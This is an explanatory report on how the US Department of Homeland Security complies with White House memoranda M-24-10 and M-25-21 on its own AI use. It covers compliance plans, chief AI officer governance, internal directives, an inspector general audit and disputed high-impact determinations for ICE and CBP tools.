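# How the US Department of Homeland Security plans to comply with White House rules on its own use of AI (M-24-10 and M-25-21)

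## The two White House memoranda and the plans DHS published

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is the US federal department responsible for border security, immigration, air travel screening, disaster aid and much federal policing. Its components, the agencies and offices within the department, do most of the work. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) inspects people and goods at the border and patrols the land between crossings. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests, detains and deports noncitizens and investigates cross-border crime. U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) decides applications for work permits, residence and citizenship. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens air passengers, and the Coast Guard enforces the law and rescues people on the water. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency protects computer networks,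 and the Federal Emergency Management Agency distributes disaster aid.

*AI at DHS* (Hysen, 2024) reports that the department had 158 active AI use cases in December 2024, up from 67 in 2023, though part of the rise came from new federal guidance that required agencies to report more. A use case is one application of AI to one task. Hysen was then the department's Chief AI Officer (CAIO), the official who makes the final decisions on risk. Mistakes can do far more harm in some use cases than in others. At USCIS, a model checks whether the photo an applicant uploads for a work permit is good enough to print, and the applicant can send another if it is not. At ICE, a model called Hurricane Score, since retired, rated the risk that a person released from detention would fail to comply with monitoring, and officers considered the score when they decided the person's case. By July 2026, according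 to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*, DHS had more than 50 use cases in the category for which federal policy requires extra safeguards.

Critics worry most about surveillance. In the opinion piece *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026), an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, points to license plate readers that can track cars across the country, an app that ICE agents use to map potential deportation targets, and another that agents have used to photograph and identify protesters. MeriTalk reported that 142 organizations had already asked then-Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas in 2024 to suspend any AI in immigration enforcement that did not meet federal requirements by December 1.

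### What an OMB memorandum is and whom it binds

Those requirements came from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that prepares the president's budget and supervises how agencies carry out policy. OMB set the rules for the government's own use of AI in two numbered memoranda from its director to the heads of agencies. Under President Biden, it issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), known by its number, M-24-10. Under President Trump, it rescinded that memorandum and replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025).

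Both memoranda bind executive departments, military departments, government corporations and independent regulatory agencies. They cover AI that an agency develops, uses or buys, and AI that others, such as contractors, use on its behalf. DHS is one of roughly two dozen large agencies under the Chief Financial Officers Act, which must also have an AI governance board of senior officials and a public AI strategy, among other duties. Vought's memorandum "does not create rights or obligations for the public", so a traveler whom a faulty system flags would have to seek a remedy under other law.

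The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue a memorandum of this kind, and both OMB directors cite section 104 of the Act as the basis for compliance plans, the public documents in which agencies set out how they will meet the memorandum. The Department of Housing and Urban Development's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Sidle, 2025) also cites the Act alongside the memorandum. Each agency must post a plan within 180 days of a memorandum or any update to it, and again every two years until 2036. An agency that neither uses nor expects to use covered AI may instead post a written statement saying so. The sentence that imposes this duty is identical in M-24-10 and M-25-21, though much else changed between the two administrations.

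An AI use case inventory is an agency's public list of its AI use cases, with their status, risk category and safeguards. The requirement to publish one began separately, with Executive Order 13960 of December 2020, and Congress later wrote it into the Advancing American AI Act. According to Hysen, DHS has published an inventory every year since 2022. The inventory is the main public record for checking a plan.

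### The two memoranda compared

| | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Issued | March 28, 2024, by Young | April 3, 2025, by Vought |
| Stated aim | Advance AI governance and innovation while managing risks, particularly to the public's rights and safety | Accelerate federal use of AI through innovation, governance and public trust |
| Risk categories | Rights-impacting AI and safety-impacting AI | High-impact AI |
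| Deadline for safeguards | December 1, 2024 | 365 days after issue (April 3, 2026) |
| Deadline for the compliance plan | 180 days after issue (September 24, 2024) | 180 days after issue (September 30, 2025) |
| Outside the memorandum altogether | National security systems; rules for AI outside government; examination of an AI product whose provider is an enforcement target; general testing standards; research not aimed at an agency application | The same |
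| Exempt from the safeguards | Intelligence Community; AI used only to evaluate a purchase or to carry out the required tests | Intelligence Community; limited pilots that the CAIO certifies |

Both memoranda require agencies to follow minimum practices, such as testing and an impact assessment, for AI in a risk category, and to stop using AI that doesn't comply. M-24-10 had two such categories. AI was rights-impacting if its output served as a principal basis for a decision about a specific person or entity, with a legal or similarly significant effect on civil rights, equal opportunity or access to critical services. It was safety-impacting if its output could significantly affect human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. M-25-21 merges the two into high-impact AI and keeps the phrase "principal basis", but omits the environment. Both memoranda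 also list presumed categories, which are types of use that OMB treats as risky unless the agency determines otherwise. Both lists include many law enforcement and immigration uses, so a large share of DHS's AI use is treated as risky by default.

The two memoranda differ in tone, though. M-24-10 directed agencies not to use AI unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed its risks. M-25-21 directs them to "remove unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" and calls for safeguards in proportion to the risk.

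Both memoranda use the definition of AI in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 and add the same notes on how to read it. Together, these cover machine learning and generative AI, with no system too simple to qualify, but exclude systems that follow only rules written by humans. The memoranda's other rules apply only to systems that meet this definition. For example, ICE's Risk Classification Assessment generates recommendations on whether to detain people after an immigration arrest, but Hysen wrote that DHS does not consider it AI, so the safeguards for risky AI do not apply to it.

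The exclusions also limit what the public can see of DHS's AI, and they mean that a plan under M-24-10 or M-25-21 covers most of that AI but not all of it. The department has offices that belong to the Intelligence Community, and it runs some national security systems. Hysen explained that a separate national security memorandum of October 2024 governed AI in both, and DHS left those uses out of its inventory. The inventory also omits certain off-the-shelf products, such as the spam filters in email systems.

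### The plan of September 2024

DHS appears to have met the first deadline a day early. Its playbook on generative AI (DHS, 2025) lists the compliance plan under September 2024, and the linked file's name includes the date September 23. FedScoop's *U.S. agencies publish plans to comply with White House AI memo* found 22 plans online in the week of the deadline, but the Departments of Justice and Education and the Social Security Administration had only promised theirs.

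The plans share an outline because OMB supplied a template. The Department of Justice's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024) starts with governance, covering the agency's AI bodies, its inventory, and the use cases that the inventory leaves out. It then covers innovation, starting with barriers to the responsible use of AI. HUD's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (Singh, 2024) also puts governance first. According to FedScoop, agencies also explained how they would decide whether a use affects rights or safety. The DHS plan very probably follows the same order.

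The fullest account of what DHS itself wrote is Biometric Update's *Federal departments, agencies issue plans to implement OMB AI policy*. The article credits the DHS plan with a long list of uses that count as rights-impacting unless shown otherwise, from predicting crime to monitoring social media, but the wording is OMB's. The list matches the second part of Appendix I of M-24-10, which applied to every agency, so it also covers student cheating, mortgage underwriting and child custody, which are odd concerns for a homeland security department. Biometric Update also prints several of the entries twice.

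A passage on buying biometric systems, which identify people by their faces, irises, fingerprints or gait, has the same origin. It advises buyers to check whether a vendor collected its data lawfully and to ask for test results on accuracy. Young gave all agencies this advice in nearly identical words, but said only that they "are encouraged to" follow it. Biometric Update at one point says DHS components "must" ask for the test results. DHS may have copied OMB's text into its plan, or the reporter may have drawn on both documents. Either way, the article is no evidence that DHS took on any duty of its own when it buys face recognition.

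Little remains after this check, but it does seem to be the department's own. Biometric Update quotes DHS as saying that it had taken a "coordinated, ongoing approach" to barriers, with three examples: an AI Task Force, a policy on face recognition and face capture, and a policy on commercial generative AI. DHS also intended to write a strategy for removing barriers, based on an existing AI roadmap. The article mistakenly calls this the White House's roadmap. CDO Magazine's *A Peek into Homeland Security’s Debut AI Roadmap* (2024) reported it in March 2024 as the department's own, announced by Mayorkas and Hysen.

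These measures were meant to address barriers that DHS did not name. This is consistent with the later finding in FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* that the department had listed none in 2024. DHS also pledged in the plan to create a risk management framework, a common procedure for judging and reducing the risks of AI.

The department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, was less satisfied with how DHS carried out such intentions. In early 2025, Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025) reported that his office had praised several steps, including the appointment of a CAIO, but had identified 20 areas for improvement. Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says* quotes the office's finding that DHS had an AI strategy but "did not develop an implementation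 plan" for it.

### The plan of September 2025

M-25-21 required a new plan from every agency. Carahsoft, a technology vendor that lists these documents, dates the DHS plan September 30, 2025, the deadline. It gives the same date for the department's AI strategy, a separate document on how DHS intends to expand its use of AI. Around then, FedScoop found about 20 plans in total, and for nine of the large agencies it found neither a plan nor a strategy. The Justice Department, the closest counterpart to DHS in law enforcement, was again among the late agencies.

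The outline changed with the administration. *Compliance Plan Office of Management and Budget Memorandum M-25-21* (Kuppa, 2025), the Department of Labor's plan, follows the order of M-25-21 itself. It first covers innovation, including barriers, the sharing of AI resources, and talent. It then covers governance, followed by public trust, where it deals with high-impact AI.

This time DHS did name barriers. According to FedScoop, the department is concentrating on IT infrastructure and data governance, including by introducing common, consolidated IT tools across its components and moving "to continuous authorization of IT systems". A federal IT system needs formal security approval before it can operate. Under continuous authorization, an agency monitors the system continuously instead of periodically repeating the whole approval. DHS was following guidance from OMB, which recommended this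 approach in 2024 and told agencies in 2025 to revisit their policies on it.

Like DHS, the Departments of Energy and Transportation, the General Services Administration and the Social Security Administration all cited both data and IT infrastructure as barriers. Energy used almost the same wording as the year before. Transportation was more candid than most and blamed "structural impediments to execution" rather than a shortage of ideas. Two small agencies reported no specific barriers.

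FedScoop reports that DHS had kept its 2024 pledge to create a risk management framework, and that the framework covered high-impact AI. This is progress, but the reported description gives little detail. DHS called its method a "risk-based and mission-essential approach" that takes account of the context and potential impact of each use. Other agencies were more specific. Labor described a form on which staff record how a use meets the requirements, Energy had a working group with a checklist, and Transportation named a review committee and a database for tracking decisions. DHS did set out a detailed process for waivers, the CAIO's written decisions to excuse a use case from one or more safeguards.

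Agencies must also explain in their plans how they will bring their internal AI rules into line with the memorandum. DHS's main internal rule is Directive 139-08, from 2025. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that a revised version took effect in September 2026 and is mostly consistent with the old one. Among other edits, DHS removed or rewrote language on equity, underserved communities and environmental efficiency, all of which M-24-10 covered and M-25-21 does not.

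DHS also added an instruction to share its custom-developed code and AI models within the department and across government, and to release AI code as open-source software. M-24-10 already required agencies to share and publish such code, although Wilkinson connects DHS's addition to M-25-21. M-25-21 softened the duty to publish by adding "where practicable".

Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Wilkinson that open-source release could be a real gain in transparency. But he worried that one DHS component might reuse a model that another had reviewed for a different mission, even though the privacy and civil rights analysis might not fit the new use. M-25-21 treats a significant change of context or purpose as a "significant modification", and for high-impact AI it requires the impact assessment to state when such a change calls for a new assessment.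 This safeguard works only if the component reusing the model recognizes that its own use is high-impact.

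## Who governs AI at DHS

The DHS component that uses an AI system is the first to judge its risk. Hysen described the review that followed in 2024. A good example is the review of ICE's Hurricane Score, a model that rated whether people released from detention would comply with monitoring.

### The review of a use case

Each component has a senior official responsible for AI. Under the procedure Hysen described, ICE's official examined Hurricane Score with lawyers and subject matter experts and made an initial decision on whether it affected rights or safety. Three headquarters offices then checked that decision: those of the Chief Information Officer (CIO), who runs the department's technology; the Chief Privacy Officer; and the Officer for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties. Hysen, as CAIO, made the final decision. He found the model rights-impacting because officers weighed its score, among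 many other factors, in law enforcement and immigration decisions.

ICE then had to show that it was following OMB's minimum practices or stop using the model. Reviewers from across the department found that ICE was not testing the output enough for bias. Hysen's team worked with ICE to compare the scores with records of who had absconded and check whether accuracy varied with age, gender or nation of origin. He reported that the tests showed no demographic bias and concluded that the model complied. His account gives no error rates, so outsiders cannot use it to check his conclusion.

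Face recognition uses went through a shorter review process because DHS had already approved them under a separate directive of September 2023. In 2024, DHS re-examined those approvals against OMB's requirements.

The procedure's one obvious weakness was that Hysen was also the CIO, so his own office took part in the headquarters check before he made the final decision. Only the privacy and civil rights offices were outside both the component and his chain of command.

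### What OMB requires of the CAIO and the board

M-24-10 required each agency to name a chief AI officer (CAIO) within 60 days and listed 21 duties for the CAIO, grouped under coordinating the use of AI, promoting innovation and managing risk. At a large agency such as DHS, the CAIO had to be a senior executive or the equivalent, with enough standing to deal regularly with the deputy secretary. Some categories of AI use were presumed risky, and only the CAIO could decide that a particular use in one of them did not meet the definition of risky AI. The CAIO could not delegate that decision and had to report it to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days.

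M-25-21 keeps the post of chief AI officer (CAIO) but changes its emphasis, directing the CAIO to "champion" the agency's AI goals. The CAIO must still set up a process for identifying high-impact AI, track those uses centrally, oversee compliance, and arrange an independent review before anyone accepts the risk of a high-impact use. But another "appropriate agency official" may now decide that a use in a presumed category is not high-impact, and need only notify the CAIO in writing. The CAIO can overrule that official at any time. Agencies must also let trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept risk, and OMB encourages agencies to choose officials who are accountable for the results of the use.

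This is a significant change for DHS, which may keep the final stage of Hysen's review although OMB no longer requires it.

The deputy secretary or an equivalent official chairs the agency's AI Governance Board, and the chief AI officer (CAIO) is vice-chair. Both memoranda allow an agency to use an existing body as its board. Because they leave decisions on individual use cases to officials, the board mainly sets policy, removes barriers and settles questions that involve several offices.

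M-24-10 required the full board to meet at least twice a year, but M-25-21 sets no minimum. It also drops the official responsible for equity from the list of members and requires others, such as those for procurement and customer experience, only "when relevant". The board must still include officials responsible for privacy, civil rights, civil liberties, IT, cybersecurity, data, budget, statistics and law.

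According to Hysen, the DHS board told the department in early 2024 to disclose as many AI use cases as possible, even if it had to withhold some details. Staff then reviewed sensitive uses that DHS had previously left off its inventory and concluded that they could publish at least some information about every use that M-24-10 covered. OMB would have accepted combined totals for uses too sensitive to list individually, so a later board could disclose less without breaking OMB's rules.

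### One person as promoter and watchdog

Mayorkas named Hysen the department's first CAIO in September 2023. Hysen was already CIO and co-chair of the AI Task Force that Mayorkas had created that April. DHS (2023) announced that his job was to "harness AI's enormous potential and ensure its responsible use". In June 2023, Hysen had told a Senate subcommittee that AI was a significant opportunity for the department but that the risk of "unintended disparate impact" was real, according to the trade publication HSToday.

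Both memoranda allow a CIO to serve as CAIO if they have significant expertise in AI. DHS was not unusual in combining the posts. A Stanford HAI white paper on federal AI leadership (2025) has a separate section on "dual-hatted" CAIOs.

There is a practical case for the arrangement. Young expected CAIOs to set up controls that keep noncompliant AI out of use, and to help colleagues weigh AI risks when they give IT systems security approval. A CIO already has technical staff, a budget and authority over many of these systems. A CAIO without those resources would have depended on the CIO's cooperation, and might have found it harder to get ICE to run new tests on Hurricane Score within months.

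The argument against having one person serve as both CIO and CAIO is that the roles conflict. A CIO succeeds by delivering technology, while a CAIO must sometimes delay or stop it. If one person holds both posts, nobody outside the technology office has to agree to the final decision. The CIO post has also become more open to political appointment. Wilkinson (2026) explains in *DHS CIO Antoine McCord to exit agency* that the government's personnel office reclassified CIO positions from "career reserved" to "general", which eased the restrictions on who could hold them.

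Separating the posts would only partly solve this problem, because OMB asks any CAIO both to promote AI and to manage its risks. Having reviewers who do not report to the CAIO is probably the more important protection.

### From Hysen to McCord and Schutt

Antoine McCord became CIO in March 2025, after working at the defense technology company Anduril, in the Marine Corps and in the intelligence community. He also ran the department's biometric identity office and served as acting chief information security officer, a combination that a former DHS official described to Wilkinson as "triple-hatted". Wilkinson does not list CAIO among his posts, so it is unclear from her account whether he also took over that role from Hysen.

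McCord reorganized the CIO's office and moved headquarters staff into important CIO posts in the components. DHS said the changes would streamline operations and strengthen coordination. During his tenure, the department expanded its use of AI and spent more on biometrics, while advocates complained that controls lagged behind and transparency had weakened. The timing alone does not show that his combination of posts caused this. He was back at Anduril by October 2026 (Wilkinson, 2026, *Former DHS CIO lands back at Anduril*).

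Kyle Schutt succeeded him as CIO on August 31, 2026. The appointment is an acting one, according to a staff email from Brian Cavanaugh, the under secretary for management, reported in Jamison (2026), *Kyle Schutt to Serve as Acting DHS Chief Information Officer*. Schutt also took over the biometric identity office. It is unconfirmed whether he is also CAIO, as the reports of his appointment do not mention that post. An agency must notify OMB within 30 days when its CAIO changes or the position falls vacant, but that notice does not go to the public.

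Schutt, a software engineer, was chief technology officer of an online fundraising platform and helped develop another for the Republican Party. From early 2025 he worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, until it dissolved in July 2026. Cavanaugh praised his expertise and his understanding of the department's technology priorities.

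*DHS picks new CIO with deep DOGE roots* (Wilkinson, 2026) cites ProPublica's reporting that Schutt was partly responsible for closing the Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, one of the two independent checks in Hysen's review. Even with the office closed, M-25-21 requires the governance board to include officials responsible for civil rights and civil liberties.

### Directive 139-08

DHS Directive 139-08 sets out what staff must do when they buy, test or use AI, and how to report incidents. Randolph Alles, then under secretary for management, signed it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance* reported that the directive replaced a policy statement Mayorkas had issued in August 2023.

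The directive has a wider scope than OMB's safeguards. According to CDO Magazine, it also covers AI in the department's intelligence offices, which OMB exempts. As first issued, it prohibited staff from:

- relying on AI output as the sole basis for a law enforcement or civil enforcement action, or for denying government benefits;
- using AI to make or support decisions that rest on unlawful or improper consideration of characteristics such as race, religion or disability, or of predictions of future behavior;
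- improperly profiling, targeting or discriminating against people on those grounds, or in retaliation for exercising their constitutional rights;
- conducting unlawful or improper surveillance or tracking on a large scale;
- giving DHS data or AI output to third parties for uses that violate the law or government policy;
- using AI in any other way that violates the law or government policy.

These bans are fairly narrow. Several apply only to conduct that is "unlawful" or "improper", and someone has to decide what is improper. Hurricane Score, for example, predicted future behavior, and Hysen had cleared it only weeks before Alles signed the directive. An officer who relies mainly on an AI output but also considers one other fact would not break the ban on using AI as the "sole basis" for enforcement. OMB's safeguards are meant for this situation, because they apply when the output is "a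 principal basis" for a decision.

Wilkinson found that the September 2026 revision, besides changing equity language and code sharing, reworded the chief privacy officer's duty. The officer previously had to ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections, and now has to ensure that it "complies" with them. A component might, for example, combine several databases that it may lawfully hold and learn far more about people than any one of them reveals. That could erode privacy without breaking a rule, and the privacy officer would have less reason to object under the new wording.

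DHS kept the ban on improper large-scale surveillance with minimal changes but let the CAIO waive any of the directive's requirements. A $125 million contract that ICE awarded to Thomson Reuters Special Services that same month will test the ban. The company's services would make it possible to monitor one million people and identify potential crime and fraud before it happens. An ICE spokesperson told Wilkinson that the office of ICE's own CIO will assess whether any use of AI in this work is consistent with the directive, so the component that wants the system will again be the first to judge it.

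### How CBP applies the rules

One component, CBP, managed more than half of the department's AI inventory in August 2025, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *CBP, Johns Hopkins Leaders Tout Operational Advances in AI*. Its CAIO at the time, Joshua Powell, was also its chief innovation officer, so one person was responsible for both promoting and overseeing AI at CBP, much as Hysen had been at headquarters.

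CBP, a DHS component, has its own directive, *U.S. Customs and Border Protection Artificial Intelligence Use and Reporting* (2025). It sets procedures for reviewing, approving, tracking and monitoring AI from planning to retirement. CBP staff must determine whether a system is high-impact and complete an impact assessment for systems that affect civil rights, safety or access to services.

Fast Company's *Here are Custom and Border Protection's rules for using AI* is based on a copy of the rules that the magazine obtained through a public records request. CBP repeats the department's central bans, including those on unlawful surveillance and on using AI as the sole basis for a law enforcement action. It adds special approvals for "high-risk" AI and requires staff to verify generative AI output before sharing or acting on it. CBP also has an internal procedure for handling reports that an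 official is using AI for a prohibited purpose.

On paper, these instructions are more practical than a list of bans. But Fast Company identified several workarounds, and its sources feared that CBP could still misuse the technology and questioned whether and how the agency enforces its rules. Outsiders cannot judge enforcement from an internal complaint procedure unless CBP publishes the outcomes.

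### The inspector general's audit

The department's inspector general had raised similar doubts about enforcement across DHS. His office's audit report (dated January 30, 2025, according to AILA's *DHS OIG Publishes Report on DHS’s Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) covered the department's AI strategy, its oversight of privacy and civil rights, and the data behind its public reporting. The most serious findings concerned the strategy's missing implementation plan and the two offices that were supposed to check the CAIO's work.

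The Privacy Office had no formal process for choosing which programs needed a privacy compliance review, ranking them by urgency, or making sure staff finished the reviews. Biometric Update reports that an internal check in 2024 found several incomplete reviews, some of them on generative AI tools. The civil rights office had drafted but not finished a framework for assessing AI risks, and had no formal process for overseeing AI once it was in use. The auditors attributed the weak monitoring to a lack of resources.

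They also found that DHS did not collect some of the data it needed to report its AI use cases. Neither headquarters nor the components had a formal process for validating what they reported, and DHS had "limited evidence" for its view that its AI met federal requirements. Hysen's account of December 2024 described a thorough review and the department's fullest inventory yet. Both descriptions may be fair, but a thorough review one year does not ensure accurate reporting the next without a formal process for checking the data.

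The inspector general made 20 recommendations, and DHS agreed with all of them, according to Executive Gov's *Audit Flags DHS for Insufficient Governance of AI Use*. He asked the AI Task Force to update the strategy and a policy working group to develop a risk management framework. He asked the Privacy Office to track required reviews and find a way to prioritize the rest, and the civil rights office to complete its own framework and secure enough staff and money for ongoing oversight. He also wanted components to adopt the department's common process for identifying, assessing and tracking AI use cases, according to Nextgov.

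DHS agreed to act on the recommendations, but its agreement was not evidence that it had done so. The clearest sign of progress is the risk management framework that DHS reported in its September 2025 compliance plan. The recommendations to the civil rights office seem less likely to be carried out. If ProPublica's account of the office's closing is correct, DHS would first have to assign the recommended work to someone else.

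## How DHS decides which uses are high-impact

DHS has to answer up to three questions to decide whether a use case needs OMB's safeguards: whether the system is AI, whether the use falls in a category that OMB presumes to be high-impact, and whether the output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. A use that meets this last definition needs the safeguards even if it is outside every presumed category. If DHS determines that a use in a presumed category doesn't meet the definition, the safeguards aren't required.

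### Whether the system is AI

ICE's Risk Classification Assessment shows how much can depend on the definition of AI. After an immigration arrest, the tool uses a person's community ties, criminal history and special vulnerabilities to assess whether they might flee or endanger the public. An ICE officer decides the case and a supervisor reviews the decision. Staff previously did these assessments on paper.

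Hysen found that the tool only automates rules that people wrote and does not learn or change based on data. Such systems fall outside OMB's definition of AI, so he left it out of the inventory. He added that the department's ordinary IT and privacy oversight still applied.

His reading follows OMB's text closely, but it has an odd result. Hurricane Score needed the safeguards because it was AI, even though it did not suggest whether to detain anyone, while the Risk Classification Assessment, which makes recommendations on detention, needed none of them. OMB's definition of AI depends on the technique a system uses, so a biased rule written by a person can do the same harm as a biased model without triggering OMB's testing requirements.

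### Presumed categories and the change of wording

The law enforcement uses that M-25-21 lists as presumed high-impact include identifying suspects, matching faces and fingerprints, monitoring social media, applying digital forensics and tracking people's locations. A separate entry covers risk assessments of foreign nationals who seek to enter or stay in the country.

The merger of the two risk categories into one also changed some of the key words:

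| | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| When OMB presumes that a listed use is risky | The AI is used "to control or significantly influence the outcomes" | The AI "serves as a principal basis for an agency decision or action" |
| Effect on rights | "legal, material, binding, or similarly significant effect", from a decision about a specific person or entity | "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" |
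| Effect on safety | "potential to significantly impact" safety | The same test as for rights |
| What an official needs to determine that a listed use is not risky | A documented risk assessment specific to the system and its context | "written documentation" |

The first change matters most. Under M-24-10, an AI tool that significantly influenced an immigration decision was presumed to be risky. To rebut that presumption, the CAIO had to show that the tool was not a principal basis for the decision. M-25-21 uses "principal basis" in both the presumption and the definition of high-impact. Read literally, the presumption now applies only to uses that already meet the hardest part of the test, so it adds little. DHS does not seem to read it that way, because its inventory still has a label for uses that are "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact".

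M-25-21 also shortened the list. It omits detecting emotions or deception and forecasting migration, which M-24-10 included and which could interest a border agency. Such a use could still be high-impact, but if DHS decided it was not, it would not have to document why.

The safety part of the new definition drops the word "potential", so an agency could argue that it no longer covers a system whose failure would be serious but unlikely. However, Vought's overview describes high-impact AI as AI that "could have significant impacts when deployed", which counts against that argument.

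### The photo check and the surveillance towers

Hysen explained two of his 2024 determinations in detail. The easier one concerned the USCIS model that checks photos for work permits. The model was presumed to be rights-impacting because it uses biometrics in connection with access to immigration services. Hysen's determination that it was not rights-impacting is hard to dispute, because the model has no effect on whether USCIS approves the application.

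CBP's Autonomous Surveillance Towers, which stand along the border and use several kinds of sensors to detect people, animals and vehicles, were a harder case. The AI distinguishes a human from an object of similar shape, and agents review every image alert before deciding whether to act. Tracking people's locations for law enforcement is a presumed category, but Hysen determined that the AI was not a principal basis for any decision affecting rights. He said he would change his mind if the model predicted whether a person belonged to a smuggling group, or if its alerts sent out agents automatically.

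The CAIO did not put the towers in a risk category, but he told CBP to meet the minimum practices by February 1, 2025, because of public interest in the towers. A CAIO can therefore require safeguards without putting a use in a risk category. However, CBP would have been following his instruction rather than OMB's rule, and a later CAIO could withdraw that instruction.

Government auditors reported that DHS planned to expand from 830 surveillance towers to 2,300 by 2034, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The Marshall Project (2026), a news organization that covers criminal justice, reported that DHS treats the towers as exempt because they only detect. EFF objects that the towers can take high-resolution images, which the government could analyze later. This is a serious privacy concern, but it doesn't show that the determination was wrong, because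 OMB's test applies to the output of a particular AI use. DHS would have to assess any later analysis by AI, such as face recognition, separately.

### ELITE

The most disputed determination under M-25-21 concerns Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting for Enforcement (ELITE), an app that ICE agents use to map potential deportation targets. The technology company Palantir supplies the app, which ICE began using in June 2025.

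According to the tool's entry in DHS's inventory, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, the AI extracts addresses from records such as rap sheets and warrants. These records are hard to search because their format varies. Commercial large language models find the addresses and put them into a standard form. Officers from ICE's deportation branch then review the leads, decide which are worth pursuing and share them with other offices to coordinate operations.

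DHS acknowledges that the use falls in a category presumed to be high-impact but determined that it was not. It reasons that the outputs "are limited to normalized address data" and are not a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on individuals. It adds that officers check the output against its source and base enforcement decisions on a full investigation.

The entry describes the outputs as "enriched leads that include AI-extracted addresses", but its justification for the determination mentions only addresses. The difference matters because a lead identifies whom an officer should look for as well as where.

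M-25-21 gives DHS some support for assessing the AI separately, because its requirements apply to the functions of a system that use AI, not to the whole system. If the language model only extracts addresses and ordinary software does everything else, DHS needs to assess only the address extraction. But the requirements also cover any function that is "reliant on AI". A map or lead built from AI-extracted addresses would seem to qualify, and an incorrect address could send armed officers to the wrong home.

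DHS classified another ICE tool even more leniently. DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* describes a language model that summarizes tips from the public and helps staff find the urgent ones sooner. The inventory lists this as a law enforcement use but labels it "not high-impact", without first presuming it to be high-impact. Sorting tips is not on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses, but identifying suspects is, and a tip may well lead to that.

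### The counts

By December 16, 2024, Hysen had placed 39 use cases in a risk category, 29 of them in use and 10 not yet deployed. Another 27 were of kinds presumed to belong in a risk category, but he had determined that they did not. In January 2026, FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 51 active use cases as high-impact, 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, and 108 as not high-impact.

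In 2024, DHS had 66 use cases that were either in a risk category or presumed to be, and it had determined that 27 of them (41%) were not risky. In January 2026 the figure was 46 of 97 (47%). Many of the 46 were at CBP and ICE. Varoon Mathur, a former senior AI adviser at OMB, told FedScoop that the classifications were "jarring to see".

The rise does not show that DHS became more lenient, because the two counts use different definitions of risk and may cover different stages of use. DHS also changed its labels for those stages between the 2024 and 2025 inventories, according to *Glossary*, a guide on an independent site that republishes the inventory. The percentages are also not exactly the share of presumed uses that DHS removed from the risk category, because some of the 39 and the 51 may have met the definition without being on OMB's list.

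Published totals of DHS's AI use cases for January 2026 differ. FedScoop's three groups add up to 205, MeriTalk counted 209 active use cases, and Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) gave a total of 238. Nextgov also found that 86 uses were for law enforcement and that DHS classified only 35 of these as high-impact, so more than half of the department's law enforcement uses did not have to meet OMB's safeguards.

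### Whether human review makes a tool less risky

FedScoop found that DHS gave similar reasons for most of the 46 uses, saying that the tool supports an officer and is not the principal basis for the officer's decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, called the definition "a pretty high definitional bar".

DHS can cite a footnote in M-25-21 for support. M-25-21 states there that AI can be part of a decision process in a high-impact category without being high-impact itself, if its output is not actually a principal basis for the decision. The definitions in M-24-10 contained the same test but were less explicit on this point.

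Critics dispute both DHS's reading of the phrase "a principal basis" and its assumptions about people. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*, an analysis of the 2024 inventory, argues that "a principal basis" need only be an important factor in a decision, not the predominant one. This is the more natural reading because OMB wrote "a" and not "the", so a decision can have several principal bases. But neither OMB nor DHS had publicly explained how important a factor must be, leaving officials a lot of discretion.

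The objection about people concerns automation bias, which Young defined as the tendency to favor automated suggestions too much and overlook evidence against them. If officers usually accept a tool's suggestions, their review offers little protection. Froude goes further and argues that no one can review an output without being influenced by it, since the AI system has already selected what to include and ignore. But almost any information influences the person who reads it, so her argument would make nearly every AI tool high-impact and leave the word "principal" with no meaning.

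Her argument about the towers is stronger. DHS now justifies its determination by saying that the AI "merely alerts" agents when it detects something it was trained to recognize. But agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they look and go. An alert is therefore plausibly a principal basis for sending agents, and an encounter with armed agents can have a significant effect on a person. However, an agent can look at the image and see whether it shows a human, so automation bias is probably a smaller problem there than with a risk score, which an officer has no simple way to check.

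M-25-21 also addresses human review directly: "A high-impact determination is possible whether there is or is not human oversight". It tells agencies to evaluate the AI's specific output and its potential risks. Elsewhere, Vought wrote that risks can arise even when AI "merely informs" a decision. Critics can cite this passage too, but it is weaker support because it explains what counts as a risk, not which uses are high-impact.

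The memorandum's structure is better evidence for the critics. The safeguards that M-25-21 requires for high-impact AI include human oversight and training for the people who act on the output. M-24-10 specifically required training to combat automation bias. If having a reviewer were enough to make a use low-risk, a component could avoid the requirements meant to make that review reliable.

DHS has sometimes placed a use in a risk category even though people reviewed the AI's output. It counted Hurricane Score as rights-impacting, for example, although officers weighed the score among many other factors. *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*, from the think tank New America, notes that the 2024 inventory listed only one use as significantly affecting rights or safety without human intervention. DHS had placed 39 uses in a risk category, so nearly all of them must have involved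 a human.

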